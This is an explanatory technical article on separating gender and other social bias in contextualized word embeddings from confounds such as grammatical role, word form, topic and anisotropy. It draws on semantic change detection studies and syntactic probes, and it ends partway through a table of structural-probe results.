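# Separating social bias from syntax and other sources of variation in contextualized word embeddings

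## How one word's vector varies, and what counts as bias in the variation

Language models represent words as vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Older systems gave each word a single vector. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and nearly all language models since compute a new vector each time a word appears in a sentence. "Nurse" in a hospital memo and "nurse" in a novel therefore have different vectors in the same space.

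Some of that variation reflects social bias, meaning a systematic association in the model between a social group and a trait, role or evaluation that the group's definition does not imply. It is a bias when "nurse" lies closer to "woman" than to "man", but not when "mother" does, because mothers are women by definition. A word's vector also shifts with factors unrelated to stereotypes: its grammatical role (its function in the sentence, such as subject, object or modifier), its part of speech, its sense, its position and the topic of the text. Sentences about women and sentences about men may differ in several of these respects at once, so a measured gap between the two groups can combine stereotype with these other effects. Separating them requires both geometry and a decision about what should count as bias.

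### Static and contextualized embeddings

A static embedding gives each word a single vector, the same in every sentence. Word2vec and GloVe, the best-known methods, derive it from the words that appear nearby in a large body of text. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, pointed out that "man" can refer not only to a male person but also to people of either gender, and can be an exclamation ("oh man!") or a verb ("man the station"). Its static vector blends these uses in the proportions found in the text, without distinguishing what each contributed.

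A contextualized embedding is the vector a language model computes for one occurrence of a word, and it depends on the rest of the sentence. BERT uses the words on both sides, while GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses only the words that came before. Layer 0 of a model looks up a starting vector for each word, and every later layer updates each vector with information from the others. The base version of BERT has 12 layers above the input, so a researcher can take 13 vectors for the same occurrence, each of 768 numbers. ELMo, a slightly older model that several early bias studies used, has two layers above its input. Any result about a word's embedding therefore also depends on which layer the researcher chose.

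### Cosine, direction and projection

The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine does not depend on the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

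A direction is a line in the space along which some property varies, and it is represented by a unit vector g (a vector of length 1). The number w · g is the coordinate of the vector w along g. The vector (w · g)g is the projection of w onto the direction, and projecting the direction out means subtracting this projection from w, which leaves w − (w · g)g. In two dimensions, with g = (1, 0) and w = (3, 4), the coordinate along g is 3, the cosine of the angle between w and g is 0.6, and projecting out g leaves (0, 4). A subspace extends this to several perpendicular directions, and the projection of w onto the subspace is the sum of its projections onto those directions.

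The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract one vector from another, such as "she" from "he", or the average of one group of vectors from the average of another. Another way is to train a linear classifier on labeled vectors, such as a word's occurrences in sentences about women and in sentences about men. For each vector x, the classifier computes a · x + b and predicts one label if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Training adjusts a and b to make the predictions as good as possible. The vector a is perpendicular to the boundary between the two predictions, and dividing it by its length gives the direction the classifier uses to separate the labels. Researchers also use such classifiers as probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from frozen embeddings. The weakness here is that training uses any difference that helps separate the labels.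 If the word is more often an object in the sentences about women, the resulting "gender direction" will partly reflect grammar.

### Two measures from the static era

In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts, and put cosine similarity in the place of reaction time. WEAT needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association score of a single word w is

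s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over b in B)

and the effect size compares the two target sets:

(mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

The p-value comes from a permutation test, which divides the target words into two sets of equal size in every possible way and counts how often the difference is larger than the observed one. In one test, X and Y held eight male names and eight female names, while A and B held career words and family words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), the first version of the article, lists the words, which include John, Paul and Mike in X, Amy, Joan and Lisa in Y, "salary" and "office" in A, and "home" and "wedding" in B. On GloVe vectors the effect size was 1.81, out of a possible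 2. For European-American against African-American names, with pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes, it was 1.41.

These are large numbers, but this kind of effect size measures how cleanly two sets of words separate, not how far apart they are. With a single word in each target set, it is always 2 or −2, as *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) demonstrates, because the standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them. The same paper shows that WEAT can also produce an effect for target words that have no bias, because the squared length of a static vector grows with the logarithm of the word's frequency. This is mostly not a problem for gender tests, since "man" and "woman" are about equally common. WEAT can confirm that a stereotype exists in a model, but a null result does not show that there is none, as *Semantic Properties of cosine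 based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) notes.

Caliskan and her co-authors used "bias" more broadly than the definition above, to mean any prior information. They reserved "stereotyped" for bias that comes from aspects of culture known to lead to harm. The difference matters for accurate associations. In their data, a GloVe-based gender score for 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the actual share of women in those jobs. Under the definition used here, that is still social bias, because nothing in the meaning of "librarian" implies a woman.

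Bolukbasi and colleagues instead looked for a gender direction. Any single pair, even the obvious "he" and "she", has its own quirks, as "man" does, so they took the difference vectors of ten pairs (she–he, daughter–son, mother–father and so on) and extracted the first principal component, the line along which those vectors vary most. It accounted for more of the variation than all the other components together. They then split the vocabulary into gender-specific words such as "brother", whose definition includes a gender, and gender-neutral words such as "nurse". Their measure of direct bias is the average absolute cosine between the neutral words and the gender direction. For 327 occupation words in a word2vec embedding, this was 0.08. The occupations' positions along the she–he line also agreed moderately with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was, with a rank correlation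 of 0.51. To debias the embedding, the method projects the gender direction out of the neutral words but keeps it in gender-specific words such as "brother" and "queen".

*Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas, 2019) applies this to ELMo by sampling sentences that contain a gendered word, swapping the word for its counterpart, and taking the difference between the two contextualized embeddings. Direct bias for professions fell to 0.03, but the comparison is shaky because part of the fall may come from the size of the space. Two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 in the 300 dimensions of the word2vec vectors and about 0.025 in 1,024 dimensions, the usual size of ELMo's. The study's other measures did not show the same fall. When Basta and colleagues tested how well a profession's nearest neighbours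 predict its original bias score, the correlation was 0.89 for ELMo and 0.774 for the static embedding, which points to more bias in ELMo.

This sort of disagreement is common. In *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) computed 3,542 bias scores, one for every valid combination of model, layer, social attribute, formula and word list. The scores varied widely across layers, and formulas meant to capture the same bias gave conflicting results even on which layers were more biased.

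### How much a word's vector varies

None of these bias scores measures how much a word's vector varies across contexts. Ethayarajh (2019) made the first systematic measurement of this variation in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* The study used sentence collections in which the same words recur in different contexts, and kept only words with at least five contexts. ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 then computed a vector for every occurrence at every layer.

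One measure is self-similarity, the average cosine between the vectors for all pairs of occurrences of a word. It would be 1 if context made no difference. Another is maximum explainable variance, which is computed from the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on of a matrix containing the word's occurrence vectors. These values measure how much of the data lies along each of a set of perpendicular lines, starting with the largest. The maximum explainable variance is σ₁² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. Ethayarajh interprets this share as an upper limit on how well any static vector could represent the word.

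Both numbers have to be corrected for anisotropy, the tendency of contextualized embeddings to point in similar directions whatever word they belong to. In GPT-2, the average cosine between two randomly chosen words is about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. In a layer where random words average 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that occurrences of the same word are less similar to each other than random words are, though 0.95 would ordinarily suggest that context hardly matters. Ethayarajh therefore computed a baseline for each layer, the average cosine between randomly sampled occurrences, and subtracted it from self-similarity. The baseline for explainable variance is the share of variance that the first component explains in a random set of words.

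After the correction, self-similarity fell from lower to higher layers in all three models. On average, a static vector could explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's occurrences, in every layer of every model. Function words varied most, including "and", "of", "the", "to" and the possessive "'s" in ELMo. This was surprising because a word like "the" has very few senses. Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of contexts a word appears in drives the variation more than its number of meanings does. This complicates bias measurement, because a word's vector can vary widely without any change in meaning that could reflect a stereotype.

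The published numbers, including the 5% figure, make sense if they measure spread around the word's own average vector. The 5% figure would then mean that no single axis dominates the way a word varies, not that the word's identity hardly matters to its vector. If the average weren't subtracted, the share σ₁² / Σσ² couldn't fall below the average cosine between the word's vectors, assuming they have roughly equal lengths. In GPT-2, even unrelated words have an average cosine of 0.6 or more, but Ethayarajh reports an uncorrected share of only about 30%. The finding is still evidence against the idea that a model just picks one of two or three sense vectors, since switching between two senses would put much of the variation on one line.

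Measurements on newer models fit this reading. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much of the variation among occurrences of many words is associated with word identity. Across six models from the Pythia and OPT-BabyLM families, word identity accounted for 19% to 38% of the variation, and the particular context for another 56% to 72%. Word identity is thus a substantial part of a contextualized embedding, though in these models it is the smaller part.

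Nearest neighbours show a similar pattern. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, checked whether the nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 noun occurrences in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, were other occurrences of the same noun. In early and middle layers they almost always were. By the final layers, with many different nouns in the sample, the fraction fell to between 0.2 and 0.4, still far above chance. The older finding that context has more influence in higher layers therefore also holds for a 2025 model.

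The finding about function words has also held up. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) reports an experiment on two encoders, ModernBERT and a long-document version of RoBERTa. A classifier was trained to predict each document's topic from the average vector of its determiners, pronouns and prepositions alone. Across layers, accuracy rose much more steeply for function words than for content words, until the two were nearly equal. The vectors of words like "the" apparently vary so much because they absorb the meaning of the surrounding text.

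Later evidence on anisotropy is mixed. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) argues that the architecture itself produces the effect, but Machina and Mercer (2024) found a counterexample in the large Pythia models, whose embeddings spread evenly around the origin. In many models, the anisotropy comes from a few dimensions. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) splits the cosine into the contributions of single dimensions and finds that a small number of "rogue" dimensions dominate it. A bias score built on raw cosines may therefore depend on three or four dimensions out of 768, which is one reason to rescale each dimension before comparing vectors, as Houghton and colleagues did.

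### An occurrence as a sum of parts

It helps to write down the possible causes as if they simply added up:

occurrence vector = word mean + social association + syntax + sense + topic and position + remainder

The word mean is the average over all occurrences of the word. These averages make good static embeddings. Bommasani and colleagues built them from BERT and outperformed word2vec and GloVe on tests of word similarity. The syntax term covers grammatical role and part of speech, and it can be strong enough that the occurrences of one noun cluster by role. The remainder holds everything else, including unnamed differences between individual sentences. Frequency and anisotropy, which have no terms of their own, mostly affect the word mean and the scale on which the other terms are measured.

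The social term needs more care than the others because a vector can encode gender without encoding a stereotype. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) took 400 sentences with at least one gendered word, swapped the gender, and recorded how ELMo's vectors for the occupation words changed. Of the two components that stood out, one separated sentences with "he" from sentences with "she", whatever the occupation, and the other separated "lawyer" and "developer" from "nurse" and "cashier", whatever the pronoun. In "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake", the secretary is a woman, so a vector for "secretary" that encodes her gender reflects a fact about the sentence. Only the second component is social bias as defined above, because it gives the occupation a gender that the sentence doesn't mention. For the same reason,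 a shift that follows the mention of a woman counts as bias only if it is along an axis of traits, roles or evaluations, not along the gender axis itself.

Treating a word's vector as a sum of separate parts is an assumption, and Houghton and colleagues tested a version of it. They chose 78 words that serve as both noun and verb (such as "walk") and 49 nouns that serve as both subject and object, each with at least ten occurrences per class. They averaged each word's vectors within each class and split the average into four parts: a grand mean, an effect of the word, an effect of the class, and an interaction. The interaction is whatever "walk" as a verb has beyond the separate contributions of "walk" and "verb". If the additive form were exactly right, the interaction would be zero.

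The interaction was almost absent at layer 0 but grew with depth. Leaving context aside, it reached 10% to 25% of the structure for part of speech, more than the class effect itself, and 5% to 9% for grammatical role, about as much as the class effect. The additive picture is partly right, since the word and class effects are nearly perpendicular and projecting out the class direction leaves over 99% of the word effect in place. But subtracting one common "object vector" from every word does not remove all the syntax. After the shared subject–object direction was removed, a probe in the largest Pythia model could still tell a single noun's subject uses from its object uses with 84% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For noun against verb, it reached 94%. The study did not measure any social terms, so it did not test whether stereotypes interact with grammar in the same way, but there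 is no obvious reason to expect their effects to be closer to additive.

### Is the bias 1.3 or 0.5?

Suppose the parts do add up, as in this invented example. A researcher measures the word "candidate" along an axis from words of strength to words of weakness. Its vector moves 2 units toward weakness when the word is an object ("the committee questioned the candidate") and 0.5 units toward weakness when the sentence is about a woman. In the sentences collected, the word is an object in 70% of those about women and 30% of those about men.

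| | About women | About men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average when the word is an object | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Average when it is not | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Share of sentences where it is an object | 70% | 30% | |
| Average over all sentences | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The raw gap of 1.3 is the sum of 0.5 associated with the mention of a woman and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from the difference in grammatical role. Comparing objects with objects, or non-objects with non-objects, leaves a gap of 0.5. More data will not bring the raw gap closer to 0.5, because a larger sample reduces random noise but not the systematic 40-point difference in role.

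Both rows give 0.5 only because the example is additive. If mentioning a woman added 0.8 when the word was an object and 0.2 in other uses, the gap would differ by role. Weighting the roles equally would then give an average gap of 0.5, while using the mix of roles found in sentences about women would give 0.62 and using the men's mix would give 0.38.

In the simple case, the choice between 1.3 and 0.5 depends on why the roles differ. Grammatical role may be a confounder, a factor that differs between the compared groups and also shifts the vectors, so that its effect can be mistaken for bias. For example, the sentences about women may have come mostly from reports of hearings, where committees question candidates, and the sentences about men from campaign news, where candidates make speeches. Then the 0.8 results from how the sentences were collected, and the right answer is 0.5. The researcher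 should compare within roles or use a template, a fixed sentence with a slot for different words, which holds the role constant.

Confounders of this sort can even reverse a result. Osman and colleagues compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B on intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which a set of vectors varies. Nouns had a much higher intrinsic dimension, but the sample had more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they matched the two classes at 25 words each, with 400 occurrences per word, prepositions had the higher intrinsic dimension.

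Role may instead be a mediator, a factor through which the bias itself acts, so that adjusting for it removes part of what the researcher set out to measure. Perhaps writers everywhere tend to describe women as people to whom things happen and men as people who do things. In that case, grammatical role reflects the stereotype. The model has learned from text in which female candidates are questioned and male candidates speak, and that habit produces the 0.8 as much as the 0.5. The bias is then the full 1.3, and an analyst who "controls for syntax" removes more than half of it.

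The table can't settle which explanation is true, because it is the same in both cases. Deciding between them requires knowing how the sentences were collected and how people write. The relevant number also depends on the question. It is 0.5 if the question is whether the model represents a sentence about a woman differently from the same sentence about a man. If the question is what a system built on these vectors will pick up from ordinary text, where the roles are not balanced, the relevant number is 1.3. That holds even if the imbalance has innocent causes, though it would then be odd to call all of it bias. Both explanations can also be partly true. If half of the 40-point difference came from the choice of sources and half from the way people write about women, the bias would be 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9.

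## The word "phone": occurrences grouped by grammatical role and topic

The "candidate" example has a real counterpart in research on how words change meaning over time. Researchers collect a word's occurrences from two periods, compute a contextualized embedding for each, and measure how far apart the two sets are. Comparing sentences about women with sentences about men works the same way, with social groups in place of periods. Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022), in *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, examined the words with the highest change scores and found that grammar, topic and variability could all be mistaken for a change in meaning. They did not measure bias, but the comparison between women and men has the same weakness.

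### Scoring change between decades

Kutuzov and colleagues used texts from the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA) covering five decades, from the 1960s to the 2000s. They lowercased every word, reduced it to its dictionary form, and trained an ELMo model from scratch on the resulting 127 million or so words. They then took top-layer vectors for 690 words, excluding function words and rare words, and compared each decade with the next, which gave four change scores per word, or 2,760 in all.

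Each score combines two measures. If A and B are the sets of vectors for one word in two periods, then

PRT = 1 / cos(mean of A, mean of B)

APD = mean of (1 − cos(a, b)) over every a in A and every b in B

PRT (from "prototype", meaning the average vector) is 1 when the two average vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. APD is the average pairwise distance. The combined score is the mean of PRT and APD. On five sets of words that people had rated for change, the combined score's rank correlation with the ratings averaged 0.43, compared with 0.39 for either measure alone.

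A drawback of APD is that a word that varies a lot within each decade gets a high APD even if nothing changed between decades, while its PRT stays at 1. For vectors of length 1, APD equals 1 minus the dot product of the two decades' average vectors. When a word has not changed, both averages are the same vector m, and APD is 1 − |m|². This is zero only if every occurrence has the same vector. Otherwise it is close to 1 minus the word's self-similarity, Ethayarajh's measure of how alike a word's occurrences are.

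Some scores did track real changes. "Virtual" scored 0.769 between the 1980s and the 1990s, when the computing sense spread and "virtual reality" grew to almost a third of its uses. "Cell" had its highest score, 0.695, when the mobile phone sense spread quickly in the 2000s, but that was slightly below the average for all words. The words with the ten highest scores, from 0.778 to 0.794, included "banish", "designate", "mg", "progressive", "indirectly" and "traditionally". None of the ten was a textbook case of a word gaining or losing a sense.

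### Why unchanged words scored high

"Progressive" scored between 0.778 and 0.782 in all four comparisons. Its occurrences from different decades were spread evenly over the same region. Kutuzov and colleagues concluded that the word's meaning depends so much on context that any two samples look different. The published scores support this. For the last pair of decades, the combined score was 0.782 and APD alone was 0.56, so PRT must have been about 1.00, which means the average vector barely moved.

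Other words scored high because of what happened to be in the corpus. "Mg" jumped in the 1990s because recipes began to list "mg cholesterol", a phrase that appears 128 times in that decade and 123 times in the next, but never before the 1990s. "Indirectly" had a small separate cluster of 27 sentences, all from one 1994 text about company insiders who held shares "directly and indirectly". "Banish" scored highest because COHA includes most of a 1996 novel, *The Standoff*, which has a character named Banish, and lower-casing had merged the name with the verb. The word scored just as high in the next comparison, when the character disappeared.

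APD and PRT tend to produce different errors. Nine of the ten highest APD scores belonged to words like "progressive", whereas seven of the ten highest PRT scores came from bursts of a topic or a name. Kutuzov and colleagues left the reason for future work, but it follows from the formulas, since APD includes the variation within each period and PRT changes only when the average embedding changes.

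For comparison, they trained a separate word2vec model on each decade. Most of the ten highest-scoring words under word2vec were names, including Jessica, Clayton and Josh, and only "banish" was also in the top ten of the combined ELMo score. Names are fairly easy to filter out, so contextualized embeddings seem to pose the harder problems.

The score for "traditionally" came from a difference in grammar. For some reason, the 1990s texts have far fewer uses in which it modifies an adjective, as in "traditionally male" or "traditionally Christian". The word means the same in these phrases as elsewhere, but its vector depends on its grammatical role, so a different mix of roles changed the average vector. Grammar can also be hard to separate from social content, since a sample with fewer phrases like "traditionally male" differs in both.

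### Three clusters of "phone"

The effect of grammatical role is easiest to see with "phone". Kutuzov and colleagues plotted its vectors along the two dimensions in which they vary most, then read about 20 sentences from the middle of each cluster. In one cluster "phone" was the subject ("Then the phone rang"). In another it was the object of a verb or a preposition ("grabbed the phone"), and in the last it modified another noun ("a daytime phone number"). The word has the same meaning in all three clusters, and the same clusters appeared in all four decades they plotted.

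This evidence comes from reading plots and sampled sentences, without a parser to identify the roles or a count of how many occurrences fell into the wrong cluster. Role also correlates with neighboring words: when "phone" is a subject, the verb is often "rang", and when it is a modifier, the next word is often "number" or "call". The clusters may partly reflect these neighboring words. Probes that distinguish subjects from objects across many nouns and verbs test the effect of role more directly.

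Because the clusters were stable, they did not give "phone" one of the highest scores. A change in their relative sizes would have raised it. If cₖ is the average vector of cluster k, and pₖ and qₖ are the cluster's shares of the two samples, then the difference between the samples' averages is

Σ (pₖ − qₖ) cₖ

The overall average can move even if every cluster stays in place. In an extreme invented case, all subject vectors are identical, all object vectors are identical, and the subject vectors are perpendicular to the object vectors. If subjects make up 70% of both samples, PRT is 1 and APD is 0.42. If they make up 70% of one sample and 30% of the other, PRT rises to 1.38 and APD to 0.58.

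PRT and APD are calculated the same way when the two samples are sentences about women and sentences about men. If "candidate" is more often an object in one sample, both scores rise even if the model treats female and male candidates identically. Names could also raise the scores. In lower-cased text, a novel about a woman called Grace would shift the vector for "grace" in the sentences about women. PRT and APD also have no direction, so a gap that remains after every control might not lie along an axis of traits, roles or evaluations, as a social bias would.

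### Spelling and sentence position

Kutuzov and colleagues used lower-cased text and dictionary forms, so they could not see another confounder, the written form of the word. In *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021) clustered BERT vectors for English and German words whose uses annotators had already grouped by sense. They compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and around 0 for a match no better than chance. In layer 1, the English clusters scored 0.907 against the word's written form, such as singular or plural, and 0.022 against its senses. In layer 12, the last layer, the scores were 0.389 and 0.116, so the clusters still matched form more closely than sense.

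Replacing only the target word with its dictionary form cut the match with written form in layer 12 to 0.077. With clusters from that layer, the correlation between change scores and human ratings rose from 0.12 to 0.62 in German but fell from 0.21 to 0.17 in English. Ignoring form is still risky in a bias study, because if one group's sentences mostly have "candidates" and the other's mostly "candidate", part of the gap between them may come from the plural.

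The word's position in the sentence mattered much less. Laicher and colleagues labeled each occurrence by whether the word was among the first three words, the last three, or in between. The match between these labels and the BERT clusters was never above 0.027, even when they replaced words with their dictionary forms.

Whether the word is in the first or second sentence of a pair can matter more, because BERT was originally trained on pairs of sentences. The model adds one learned vector to every word of the first sentence and a different one to every word of the second. Since each layer adds its result to its input, part of this learned vector remains in the output. In *What do you mean, BERT?*, Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019) fed pairs of consecutive sentences from books to the large version of BERT. For each word, they averaged its first-sentence vectors and its second-sentence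 vectors separately, then measured the squared distance of each vector from both averages. Vectors were closer to the average of their own group, with an effect size of 0.53.

That figure overstates the effect by an unknown amount. The average squared distance from a set of vectors to any point r equals the average squared distance to the set's own mean m, plus |m − r|². A sample's vectors are therefore always closer on average to their own mean than to another sample's, even if the two samples differ only by chance. This chance gap is larger for rare words, which fits the finding that frequent words showed smaller differences. Splitting the first-sentence vectors at random would have shown how much of the effect was noise.

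A separate test by Mickus and colleagues gives better evidence. They added up the word vectors in each sentence and compared the similarity of the two sums with human ratings. On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.48 when BERT processed the sentences separately and 0.36 when it processed them as a pair. On another, it was 0.59 and 0.37. Processing one sentence at a time solves the problem because every word then gets the same marker.

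### Random splits

Kutuzov and colleagues proposed several remedies but tested none of them. Such problems were still present when *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild* (Umarova, Lee and Kim, 2025) applied change detection to whole vocabularies instead of selected test words. Many of the high scores reflected topic or domain, according to a summary in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026).

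For words like "progressive", the proposed check was to split one decade's occurrences at random and compute the same score between the halves. If it is as high as the score between decades, the word is variable rather than changing. Laicher and colleagues had already shown why this baseline is needed. They computed the average pairwise distance within one period, which contains no information about change, and compared it with human ratings of change. In Swedish the correlations were 0.55 and 0.56 for the two periods, nearly as high as the 0.60 for their best real measure of change. In English they were lower, at 0.27 and 0.33.

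Liu, Medlar and Głowacka (2021) tested a method closely related to the random split in *Statistically Significant Detection of Semantic Shifts using Contextual Word Embeddings*. They pooled a word's occurrences from both periods and shuffled the period labels at least a thousand times. The p-value was the share of shuffles in which the periods' averages were at least as far apart as in the real data. In posts from a Liverpool football forum, "shovel" appeared 5 times in the early period and 35 times in the later one, and its p-value was 0.021, or 0.06 after correction for testing 97 words. Of the 40 words that annotators judged unchanged, 35 were not significant. The trade-off was lower sensitivity, since only 25 of the other 57 words were significant.

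Shuffling labels can also test whether a word's vectors are more spread out in one set than in another. *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* (2026) points out that directly shuffling two sets with different averages inflates the spread of the shuffled groups and can produce a significant result even when the true spreads are equal. Its test first reflects the vectors so that both averages point the same way. A bias study could use this test to check whether a word's vectors vary more in sentences about women, regardless of whether their average differs.

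None of this helps with "mg", "Banish" or "traditionally". Their contexts did differ between decades, so a random split within one decade would give a low baseline and make the change look more convincing. Liu and colleagues shuffled individual occurrences. Shuffling whole documents instead might catch a case like "indirectly", because all 27 of the odd sentences would land on the same side in every shuffle.

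### Comparing within roles

Kutuzov and colleagues suggested detecting changes in grammar by looking at the parts of speech around the word, or by learning how much weight to give each layer of the model. They thought the first option was practical only for a small, fixed list of words, but most bias studies have such a list. A more direct method would be to parse every sentence, compute the gap separately for subjects, objects and modifiers, and average the results with the same weights for both groups.

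Pooling different kinds of words can reverse the sign of a correlation, as *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) found on the Taiwanese forum PTT. Across all words, APD had a correlation of −0.20 with another measure of change, but the correlation was positive within function words and within content words (0.19 for content words). However, this analysis grouped different words by class rather than grouping the occurrences of one word.

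The closest test of a comparison within roles uses counts instead of embeddings. In *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles*, Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) parsed texts in four languages and, for each grammatical relation, listed the words connected to each target word. They then measured how much each list changed between periods and averaged the large changes. The best version had a correlation of 0.24 with human ratings, compared with 0.14 for a simple count-based baseline and 0.58 for the best embedding model. It still gave "face" a high score because of phrases such as "face value" and "face cream", which shows that topic can still vary within a single grammatical relation.

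*The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings* (2026), from the same group, gives a word a separate static vector for each grammatical relation, so "phone" as a subject and "phone" as an object are different entries. A word's ten nearest neighbors in one relation had little overlap with those in another (0.05 to 0.14 after correcting for chance, where 1 means identical lists). Some of this difference comes from the training method, which gave each entry different contexts.

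Goworek and Dubossarsky match occurrences without a parser, by pairing each one with the most similar occurrence from the other period and averaging the distances. In the invented example with perpendicular subjects and objects, this score stays at 0 when the mix of roles changes, because every occurrence has an exact counterpart. A stricter variant allows each occurrence only one partner and gives 0.4, because 40% of the occurrences are left without a partner in the same role. On real data from seven languages, the strict variant agreed best with human ratings when the vectors were reduced to fewer dimensions. Its average correlation was 0.69 on a model specialized in word meaning, against 0.64 for both PRT and APD on the full vectors. The study did not label grammatical roles, so this improvement in measuring change does not show that the method removes grammar.

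In *Investigating the Contextualised Word Embedding Dimensions*, Aida and Bollegala (2024) found that using only the top 10% of principal components detected semantic change better than using all dimensions of a standard multilingual model, but they did not check whether the discarded components contained syntactic information.

### Comparing substitutes instead of vectors

Card (2023), in *Substitution-based Semantic Change Detection using Contextual Embeddings*, compares predicted substitutes for a word instead of its vectors. The method masks each occurrence of the word and keeps BERT's five most likely substitutes. It counts these substitutes over all occurrences in each period and measures how much the two distributions differ. Because this difference depends strongly on word frequency, Card then ranks each word against others whose frequency is within a factor of two.

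The substitutes make changes in meaning easy to see. Those for "plane" change from "line", "point" and "surface" in the 19th century to "aircraft", "jet" and "airplane" in the late 20th, and those for "graft" change from "tree" and "plant" to "corruption" and "bribery". Across five datasets, the method's average correlation with human ratings was 0.50, compared with 0.48 for the best static method in the comparison and 0.43 for the best earlier contextualized one. The approach is still in use. *DHPLT* (2026), a multilingual collection of texts from different periods, includes ready-made substitutes alongside embeddings.

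Substitutes may be less sensitive to grammar than vectors, since a noun that fits as a subject often fits as an object too. But grammatical role and neighboring words still affect them. For example, "the ___ rang" suggests "bell", while "grabbed the ___" suggests "gun" or "bag". Card did not measure how large this effect is. Because BERT is not given the hidden word, the method compares the contexts in which "candidate" appears, not the vectors the model gives the word there. It could show that BERT predicts different words in the same place for sentences about women and sentences about men, but not whether the model represents a female candidate differently from a male one.

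## What syntactic probes find in BERT

The clusters of "phone" came from plots and a small sample of sentences, so they didn't establish how reliably an embedding indicates a word's role. Researchers can test this more directly by training a probe on sentences with known grammar and counting its errors on new sentences. By this test, BERT's embeddings contain a good deal of syntax. But researchers disagree about how much of a probe's success comes from the embeddings rather than from the probe's own training or the meanings of the words. Anyone who wants to remove syntax from a bias score needs to know that the probe has actually detected syntax.

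### A parse tree as a set of distances

A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "nurses help patients", the verb "help" is the root, with "nurses" attached as its subject and "patients" as its object. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "nurses" is 1 link from "help" and 2 from "patients". Tree distance can differ sharply from distance in the sentence. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method described next, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food", where "store" is right next to "was" but 4 links away from it, while "chef" is 1 link away.

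Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the geometry of embeddings reproduces these distances. The full vectors hold much besides syntax, so their structural probe first learns a matrix B that maps each embedding h to a new vector Bh. The squared distance between words i and j is then

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

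which is the squared length of the difference between the two mapped vectors. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only B, to minimize

Σ over sentences of (1/n²) Σ over word pairs of | tree distance(i, j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |

where n is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by n² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating. The rank of B is the number of independent dimensions that survive the mapping.

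For "nurses help patients", the fit would be perfect if B put "help" at (0, 0), "nurses" at (1, 0) and "patients" at (0, 1). The squared distance from "help" to each of the other words would then be 1, and the squared distance between "nurses" and "patients" would be 1² + 1² = 2. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones and left the reason open, but part of it is geometric. In "nurses help patients daily", three words attach to "help". With ordinary distances, each would have to be 1 away from "help" and 2 away from the other two. This is impossible because each pair would have to lie on opposite sides of "help", and three words can't all be opposite each other. With squared distances, each link can have its own direction perpendicular to the others, so any tree fits.

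The distances do not distinguish subjects from objects. "Patients help nurses" has the same three distances as "nurses help patients". A second version of the probe uses the squared length of Bh to predict each word's depth, which is the number of links between the word and the root. The subject and the object both have depth 1 in both sentences, so even a perfect structural probe would not show whether BERT represents "candidate" differently as subject and as object.

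### Scores against baselines

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probe on the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed newspaper text. To turn predicted distances into a tree, they connected the words of each sentence using the set of links with the smallest total distance, then counted the correct links, ignoring direction. They also computed the rank correlation between predicted and true distances and checked how often the depth probe correctly identified the root.

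| Embeddings | Correct links | Rank correlation of distances | Correct root |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| ELMo layer 0, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| ELMo layer 0, averaged with nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% |
| ELMo layer 0 plus an untrained random layer | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% |
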